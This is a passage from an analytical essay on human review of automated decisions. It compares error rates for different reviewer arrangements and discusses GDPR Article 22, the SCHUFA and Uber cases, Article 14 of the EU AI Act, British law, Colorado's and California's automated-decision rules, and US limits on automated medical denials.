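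A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on how disagreements are settled. Suppose two equally skilled caseworkers review every claim and make mistakes independently. If either can overturn a decision alone, they catch more errors than one caseworker would but also introduce nearly twice as many. If both have to agree to overturn it, they catch fewer errors than one would but almost never overturn a correct decision.

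| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One caseworker reviews every claim | 70 | 98 | 228 |
| Two caseworkers, either can overturn | 103 | 195 | 292 |
| Two caseworkers, both must agree | 37 | 1 | 164 |
| One caseworker reviews only irregular-income claims | 16 | 9 | 193 |

The agreement rule takes less work than it seems to, because the second caseworker has to open only the 168 files that the first one wants to overturn. But the agency should not tell her which way her colleague decided, and it could mix in other files so that she can't guess. The result in the table is a best case, because two people with the same training may be misled by the same unusual payslip. If they always made the same mistakes, the second caseworker would change nothing.

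Selective review sends a person only some of the cases. The last row of the table assumes that the 100 scattered errors are spread evenly, so ten fall among the 1,000 irregular-income claims. That group then contains 110 errors, and the caseworker catches more than she adds, even though her accuracy is unchanged. She would have caught 54 errors and added 89 in the other 9,000 claims. Selective review leaves those 54 uncorrected, and some of the claimants affected may lose their rent money.

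In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group. False alarms were almost equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group.

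This is much stronger evidence than a simulated task provides, because it comes from a randomised trial of real patients. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection, since the radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas. The trial also didn't test the AI without radiologists, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they corrected. Experiments that assign separate parts of a task to people and to AI are still rare. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three, with an average gain of 0.22 that could easily have been due to chance.

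*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. The study examined one model on one task and didn't test any reviewers. The scores it used to choose cases were not validated measures of the model's confidence in its final answer, which is a problem for any agency that plans to send people only the cases where the software's confidence seems low. The benefits software might have high confidence in its forecasts for people with irregular income. In that case, none of the 100 wrongful rejections would reach a caseworker until an audit or a run of appeals gave the agency a reason to send her the whole group.

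## Human review in European and British law

Adding a human reviewer can change which legal rules apply to an agency, even if the reviewer doesn't catch many more errors. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision may no longer be "solely" automated once a person takes part in it.

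Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The invented benefits agency would probably need such a law before its software could reject claims alone.

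If the agency has no such law, it might tell a caseworker to click "approve" on every rejection. If that click counted as human involvement, Article 22 wouldn't apply, and the claimant couldn't use it to demand human intervention. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines that Zwenne (2022), a law professor at Leiden, quotes in his lecture slides. Under the guidelines, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a reviewer weighs other factors, but her involvement can't be merely symbolic. She should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. Lawyers usually call this meaningful human review.

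The claimant might also lose her right to an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask about the logic behind automated decisions. The legal researcher Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) describes a dispute over whether this right covers all automated decisions or only those under Article 22. On the narrower reading, adding a reviewer reduces what an agency must explain as well as what it must justify.

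### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company ran the software and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score, but it gave only a general outline of its method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

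The Court rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court that had referred the case said that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant. As Baum and Laux note, producing a credit score can therefore be an automated decision. The Court limited this to cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

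The judgment makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If caseworkers accept nearly all the software's proposals, a claimant could argue that the software has already decided her claim. But the Court didn't say how often people must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the software is usually right, so a court would also need to know what the caseworkers did with the files.

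### The Uber drivers

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases about Uber and one about Ola, a competing taxi app. In the Ola case, the court became the first in the Netherlands to order a company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Uber had closed drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud, but said that a specialised team had investigated before it did so. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, an article by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the court accepted a unanimous decision by two employees as meaningful human intervention.

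On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process that Uber defended, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to look at other facts too. As described, this process is close to the standard in the EU guidelines. But Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than symbolic.

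Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which persuaded the court that a person had probably intervened. An interview is imperfect evidence of this, because an employee might hold one and still do what the software recommended. An employee might also clear a driver after reading the trip records, without phoning anyone. Still, an interview can give a reviewer facts that the software never received, as callers did for staff at the Allegheny County hotline. The court also expected Uber to show that its review was real, which matters because a driver cannot see what happened in Kraków.

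In the three drivers' cases, the appeal court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to refuse requests for information about the decisions. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

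The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The only larger GDPR fine is Meta's €1.2 billion penalty, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

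The regulator had an easier question than the appeal court because, in the regulator's view, nobody had reviewed these decisions at all, so the fine doesn't settle how thorough a review has to be. The regulator also treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision, since a suspended driver can't earn money through the app. A company that suspends people automatically therefore can't rely on an employee looking at the case a week later.

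A pending collective action could bring much more of drivers' work under Article 22. In 2021, the district court thought that automatically matching drivers with passengers didn't affect drivers enough for Article 22 to apply, but the appeal court disagreed in 2023. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a 2026 writ by a Dutch foundation, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides to offer drivers and how much to pay for each. Economists hired by the foundation estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The court has not ruled on these allegations. If they succeed, Uber could hardly comply by having an employee approve each ride while a passenger waits. It would have to rely on one of the exceptions, which WIE International says it can't do,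 or change what the software decides.

Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) describes another Amsterdam appeal ruling, from January 2026, which was about whether Uber's drivers are employees, not about Article 22.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an organisation could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not end disputes about nominal reviewers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 22.

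### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the veto part of the design of high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Article 14(1) requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

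Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The developer of the benefits software might build an override function and tell the agency to have a second caseworker check the overrides.

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't prescribe the tests in the last column, but the benefits agency could run them.

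| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | How the agency could test it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Ask her which claims it handles badly, and see whether she notices a planted fault |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Compare her decisions with and without the software's proposals, some of them wrong |
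| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Ask her what a forecast of €1,260 means and how far off it could be |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Check that her overrides take effect and that managers don't discourage them |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the software in a drill and see whether staff can still decide urgent claims |

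Point (a) comes closest to covering the irregular-income fault because it mentions unexpected performance, but someone would have to give the overseer figures for the whole group.

Point (b) calls only for awareness of automation bias, not resistance to it. A provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, but a caseworker could read the warning and still accept a wrong proposal. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

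The safe state in point (e) depends on the system. A factory robot may be safe when it stands still, but stopping benefits software could leave thousands of people without money. The developer and the agency would have to decide beforehand what happens to claims in progress.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that checks a face from a street camera against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are gates. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 4%. More correct matches would also fail the check, because if each person confirms 90% of them, both would confirm only 81%. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph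 may well make the same mistake, so the real protection against false matches is probably weaker.

EU and national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These include some of the uses where a false match does the most harm. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a man after a false match.

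### The provider's duty and the deployer's

Article 26(2) separately requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act also requires the agency to inform workers and, in some cases, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

Separating the duties helps to show who is at fault. If the override works but managers forbid staff to use it, as some did in Polish job centres, the provider may have met its duty, but the agency has failed to give its staff authority. If a caseworker presses "override" and the software sends the rejection anyway, the provider is at fault.

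The Act is less clear about time. It sets no minimum time per case, so the agency might argue that two trained caseworkers with full authority are enough, even at less than two minutes a claim. A claimant could reply that caseworkers without time to open the payslips lack "the necessary support". The claimant has the better argument, since training and authority achieve little if the caseworkers don't have time to read the file.

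The agency could also satisfy the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. They think Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who can correct the system from outside. If rejection letters go out unless a caseworker stops them, she may provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. But software alone has decided the claims she never opened, so Article 22 still applies to them. Rejections she signs after a real review fall outside Article 22, but her signature doesn't show that she could stop the software or notice that it was going wrong.

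### Effective oversight or the means for it

Article 14 can be read in two ways. It requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which suggests that the oversight has to work. But Article 14(4) lists what overseers are "enabled" to do, and no clause specifies what share of the errors they have to catch.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. He finds support in the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions. Under the draft, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output. A company therefore couldn't avoid the Act's duties by adding a nominal reviewer, as some have tried to do with Article 22.

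The text fits best with a duty to make effective oversight realistic, so that a trained person with reasonable time could catch the errors that a file reveals. On that reading, a provider whose screen hid the payslips would be in breach even if the override button worked. A duty to achieve results would make the provider answer for the performance of caseworkers it had never met, and a duty to supply only a button would leave the word "effectively" with almost no meaning.

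Bauer doubts that regulators can verify such a capability. They can see that an agency appointed someone and trained her, but this is poor evidence that she would catch an error. His doubt is reasonable if regulators look only at paperwork, but they could also ask an agency for the results of tests with planted claims and for records that the Act separately requires. Article 14 doesn't require these tests, and for most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system.

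Bauer's alternative is a contract in which the provider promises to pay if the work fails. The client can't prove every failure, so the payment has to be larger than the loss. If *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the chance that the client can prove a failure, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *v* ÷ *θ*.

With €10,000 at stake and a 50% chance of proof, the provider would have to promise €20,000. That chance, *θ*, falls if the AI that checks the work is built on the same model as the AI that produced it, since both may make the same mistake. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce payments well above the loss. Bauer thinks English courts might allow them in order to protect human skill as a fallback, but he knows of no court that has done so. Even if they did, the claimant would gain little, because the developer would owe the money to the agency, not to her.

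### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

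Article 22 has applied since 2018 and led to the Uber fine. Bauer overlooks it when concluding that until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real. But Article 22 protects people only against significant decisions based on their personal data, and it doesn't require anyone to design software so that a reviewer can notice its mistakes.

Unfinished technical standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One of their drafts, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The final standard could make Article 14 more effective by requiring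 providers to measure whether overseers catch errors. If it requires only a description of the oversight measures, a provider could be presumed to comply without knowing whether those measures work.

### The British rules

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. EU law prohibits significant decisions by software alone unless an exception applies. British law now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards, although it remains stricter about sensitive data such as health records. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that a company can now rely on its own "legitimate interests", which are not among the EU's exceptions. The company has to tell people about the automated decision and give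 them a way to contest it, including human review. The firm warns that this doesn't mean Uber's process would have been legal in the UK.

The British approach relies more on review after a complaint. A driver whose account was suspended might get it back that way, but not the earnings he lost in the meantime.

The 2025 Act is clearer than the GDPR about nominal reviewers. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. EU regulators and the Amsterdam appeal court had to read a similar test into the word "solely" in the GDPR. A British minister can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could tighten or loosen the test. In AI guidance that predates the Act, the UK's data protection regulator says it expects reviewers to have real influence,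 weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and not apply it routinely.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This requires more than the power to override, because a caseworker who reads the software's proposal first may already have adopted its reasoning. Having caseworkers record their own decisions before reading the software's proposal, as the EDPS suggests, would help an agency meet this standard.

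Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgment in the time she has. He also points out that people may not know AI influenced a decision about them, and so can't challenge its role. The committee recommended an AI bill, a statutory oversight body and prior approval for high-risk systems, none of which is law. The government's AI Playbook calls for human validation of high-risk decisions, but it is guidance for officials.

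### Liability for a signature without control

Suppose a caseworker with less than two minutes per claim signs a wrongful rejection, and the claimant loses her flat. Whether the caseworker must pay compensation depends on national law. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article on this problem in Spain and France. Silva Urdaneta argues that a court should ask whether the person who signed could control the process and did so. Control requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

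These conditions resemble those that Sterz, Baum and colleagues set for an effective overseer, but they leave out the overseer's intentions. A caseworker who had an hour, the payslips and the freedom to override, but signed without reading, could be at fault whatever her intentions. A caseworker whose manager had forbidden overrides had little control.

Even if the review was poor, the claimant has to show that it caused her loss, which is difficult when a careful reviewer might have missed the error too. Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court can award compensation for a lost opportunity to avoid harm. If the software counted a loan as wages, the mistake cost the claimant €1,000, and a proper review would have had a 60% chance of catching it, a court might award her €600. If the error was instead a wrong forecast of her irregular income, which a reviewer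 would have had only a 10% chance of catching, she might get €100 for the same loss.

A caseworker's lack of control doesn't automatically make the agency or the developer liable. Silva Urdaneta would have the court determine who controlled the conditions that mattered. That could be the director if the caseworker had too little time, or the developer if the screen hid the payslips. A breach of Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act could help show that one of them failed to take proper care, but wouldn't establish liability by itself. Spanish and French rules on evidence and on employers' liability for their staff may also lead to different outcomes.

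The EU has given claimants only limited help with proof. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have changed court procedure to address the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a claimant who had lost only her benefit payments would still have to appeal or prove that someone was at fault.

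## Human review in American law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether Americans can ask a person to reconsider a machine's decision depends mostly on the state and the subject of the decision. Colorado defines in unusual detail what the human reviewer must do, and companies and consumer groups spent much of 2026 arguing over how to apply that definition.

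### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's legislators passed their first AI act, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered companies that made AI a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. According to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, no other state had such a broad law. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then, before it took effect, replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

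| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year | No |
| Notice before the company uses the tool | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
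| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "Meaningful human review", if commercially reasonable |

The provisions in the first three rows required companies to look for problems before anyone complained. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) counts them among the most controversial parts of the old act. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* adds that companies no longer have to report known risks of discrimination to the state's Attorney General.

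These duties were weaker than they sound. EIN Presswire's *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act is a Step in the Right Direction*, a 2024 advocacy statement, points out that a company could assess its own system and didn't have to carry out the remedies it described. The assessments also concerned discrimination against legally protected groups, which don't include people with irregular income. Even so, the assessments were the part of the act most likely to reveal a pattern error, because they required someone to look at more than one case. The 2026 act relies mainly on people contesting decisions made about them.

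Its definition of meaningful human review is stricter than anything in the 2024 act. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must be trained for the task. She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", such as the payslips themselves, and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its weaknesses and the main factors that produced its output. The ban on defaulting to the output goes further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires only awareness of automation bias.

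A person can ask for this review after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal, a dismissal or materially worse terms. Employees can ask, and so can job applicants who live in Colorado. People can also have wrong personal data corrected, but not predictions or scores. For example, a loan applicant could have her income figure corrected if the lender's software missed a payslip, but she would need a reviewer willing to question the software's forecast if it predicted her irregular earnings wrongly.

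Only the Attorney General can enforce these rights. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If a company ignores an applicant's request, she can't sue under the act, but she keeps any rights she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of an extra full-time position.

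The act also has large gaps. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the department's October cover letter says that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A claimant at a Colorado version of the invented benefits agency would therefore have no right to review under the act. The act treats many insurers as compliant if they fall under the state's separate insurance rules. It also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers.

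### Rule 8.7 and the reviewer's independence

The legislators left the details to the Attorney General, who proposed the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* in August 2026. The part on human review was Rule 7.7 in that draft and Rule 8.7 in an interim draft of 6 October.

Under the August text, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or, where feasible, that person's subordinate. Upper management could not influence her review, and the company had to protect her from retaliation. Rules like these would have helped the advisers at Polish job centres whose managers told them not to override. The August text also barred automated tools from assisting in the review, which would keep a second program from repeating the first one's mistake but would also rule out software that shows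 a reviewer where she disagrees with an independent benchmark.

The company would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime "where possible". If a landlord had refused to renew a tenant's lease, the suspension could keep that decision reversible until someone had read her evidence. The draft set no minimum time per case, but it required a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available to the reviewer, the written reasons and the times of the review, so an investigator could spot a decision made in under a minute.

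The complaint would determine what the reviewer had to examine. In one of the draft's examples, software predicts that a tenant won't pay her rent, partly because of reported breaches of her rental agreement. The landlord had investigated some of those breaches and cleared her, but the software didn't have this information. Running it again would be pointless, so the reviewer would have to read the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop refuses someone a credit card because her credit score is below its minimum. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as expected and doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence.

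The credit card example is hard to reconcile with the act, under which a reviewer considers the available primary evidence. A review that followed the example would also miss some faults. If software consistently underestimates irregular earnings but works as its designers expected, a reviewer who checks only for a malfunction would confirm every refusal.

The August draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, although random reversals would pass that test. At the public hearing on 26 October, participants asked whether the test should be a review's independence and quality or its effect on the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Independence and quality are better evidence of meaningful review, since a careful reviewer should often confirm a correct decision.

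A company could still refuse a review that wasn't "commercially reasonable". The August draft required it to weigh the harm to the person, and whether that harm was reversible, against the cost of the review, the company's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. The company would have to prove its case with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. A company that employed too few reviewers could cite the shortage as one factor, but could not refuse a review on that ground alone.

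The October draft changed the standards for reviewers, but not enough for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on its behalf that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override, and that Rule 8.7 went further. That account omits the act's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence, understand the tool and not default to its output. The Chamber's argument against the extra conditions on independence is stronger, because the act doesn't mention them. But a reviewer whose boss made the original decision may be unable to use that authority in practice, so the department can reasonably treat independence as part of having authority.

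### Rule 6.1 and the presumption of influence

These duties apply only if a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the act, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a company from the act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that there is "no categorical human-review exception".

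In August, the department asked the public to choose between two ways of deciding what counts as trivial. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes the stricter one, under which a tool's output could count as more than trivial even if other factors mattered more. In October, the department chose the other, a "significantly larger role" test that apparently compares the output with whatever else went into the decision. Crenshaw welcomed that choice.

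But the October draft kept a presumption that appeared in both August versions. Under Rule 6.1, the department would presume that a tool influenced a decision if three things were true:

1. The output was about the person concerned.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it.
3. The decision agreed with it.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that the presumption applies when, for example, a recruiter looks at a ranked list of applicants and hires from the top. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives a harder example from the October draft, in which a manager sees software's scores for employees who want a promotion but also interviews all of them and reads their files. The presumption still applies if her choice matches the scores.

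The employer could rebut it by showing that the manager had independently reviewed substantial information, or that the company consistently applied a fixed cut-off. Other evidence from the time of the decision could also help. Under the stricter August version, the employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before seeing the output, or had never looked at it.

The Chamber objects that the presumption treats agreement as influence. A good reviewer and a good tool should often agree, so the rule "penalizes accuracy", and companies have less reason to pay for human review if the review doesn't take them outside the act. Crenshaw argues that the presumption leaves out the half of the legal definition that requires the output to affect the outcome.

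The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little. Suppose a manager has 100 applicants and ten interview places. She glances at a tool's list of ten recommended applicants, then chooses independently of it. On average, 81 of the 90 people she rejects will also be missing from the tool's list. All 81 rejections would meet the conditions for the presumption, even though the tool influenced none of them.

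Some participants at the October hearing defended the presumptive approach. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. One answer to the Chamber is that the act expressly lets the Attorney General use presumptions to clarify when a tool materially influences a decision. The output must still affect the outcome, but a presumption changes who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant can't know what the manager was thinking when she looked at the list.

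The presumption also has limited consequences, since an employer who fails to rebut it has to explain the decision and offer a review but hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. An employer who wants to avoid those duties has a reason to let managers judge the files before seeing the scores, which the EDPS recommends to protect a reviewer's judgment. The rule is therefore defensible if employers can rebut the presumption with a short note made at the time. If the department demanded elaborate proof, the Chamber's complaint about the incentive would be much stronger.

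The department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that refuses a review must still justify the refusal with specific evidence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that under the rules a tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, if it filters the information she sees, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. After adoption, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and publication, and they become final 20 days after that.

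### California's higher threshold

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. They apply only when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a company uses the output without human involvement. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, wanted Colorado to move closer to this threshold. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

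Under the Californian rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager who interviews every candidate for promotion would probably meet this test. Her employer would then fall outside the Californian rules but still have to rebut Colorado's presumption.

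Where the rules apply, a company has to tell people in advance and usually let them opt out. One exception allows it to refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

California thus gives companies a strong reason to have a competent person review a decision before it takes effect, which could prevent more harm than an appeal afterwards. But a company that claims to have such a reviewer also avoids telling applicants about the software, much as a nominal reviewer could help a European company avoid Article 22. An applicant who never learns about the software is unlikely to question whether anyone read her file. In Colorado, she would receive a notice even if a person had made the final decision, unless the software's role was trivial.

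### Errors nobody contests

A right to review on request corrects only the errors that someone contests. Suppose a Colorado lender wrongly refuses 200 applicants in a month, 100 because the software misread a document and 100 because it underestimated irregular earnings. One in ten of each group asks for a review, and the reviewer catches 60% of the misread documents and 10% of the underestimates, as the caseworker at the benefits agency did. She corrects seven of the 200 errors. New evidence from the applicants might help her do better, but even a perfect reviewer would correct only the 20 that were contested.

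Figures from American health insurance suggest that such a low rate of complaint is realistic. KFF, a health policy research organisation, examined Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal insurance programme for older people. It found that in 2023 patients and their doctors appealed fewer than 12% of insurers' refusals to approve care in advance, and that insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, so the other refusals weren't necessarily wrong as often, but many patients who didn't appeal would probably have won.

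The August draft of Colorado's rules would make complaints easier. A company would have to give the main reasons for a refusal, disclose any score behind it and link directly to a page for requesting a review. This would help applicants who can recognise a mistake, but it would do much less for people with irregular income, who may find a slightly low forecast of their earnings as plausible as the lender did.

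Even if several successful complaints point to the same fault, the act doesn't require the lender to check its other refusals or reopen the cases of people who never complained.

### Firing and medical denials

Some American laws require a person to take part in a decision before it takes effect, whether or not anyone complains. In September 2026, California adopted such a law against firing people by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar aim in October 2025. Under such a law, a worker doesn't have to lose her job before she can ask for a human decision. But a ban on decisions by AI "alone" raises the same difficulty as the word "solely" in the GDPR.

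Several states have similar rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Software can help, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

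These laws cover patients who would never appeal, and they give the decision to someone trained to question it. Their effect still depends on whether the clinician reads the file. The Cigna doctors who, according to ProPublica, spent 1.2 seconds on each denial were also qualified, so a law that requires only a doctor's decision might not have changed their work much. Arizona's requirement of individual review gives a regulator clearer grounds to object to such quick denials.

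The laws also do not cover wrongful approvals, which is sensible from the patient's point of view. An insurer can let software approve straightforward requests and reserve its doctors for denials. This selective review focuses the doctors' time on cases where a mistake could leave someone without treatment.

These state laws have limited reach because a federal law on employee benefits generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Most Americans with insurance through a private employer belong to such plans. A patient may live in a state that requires a doctor to decide and still have no such right under her own plan.

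### Federal attempts to override state laws

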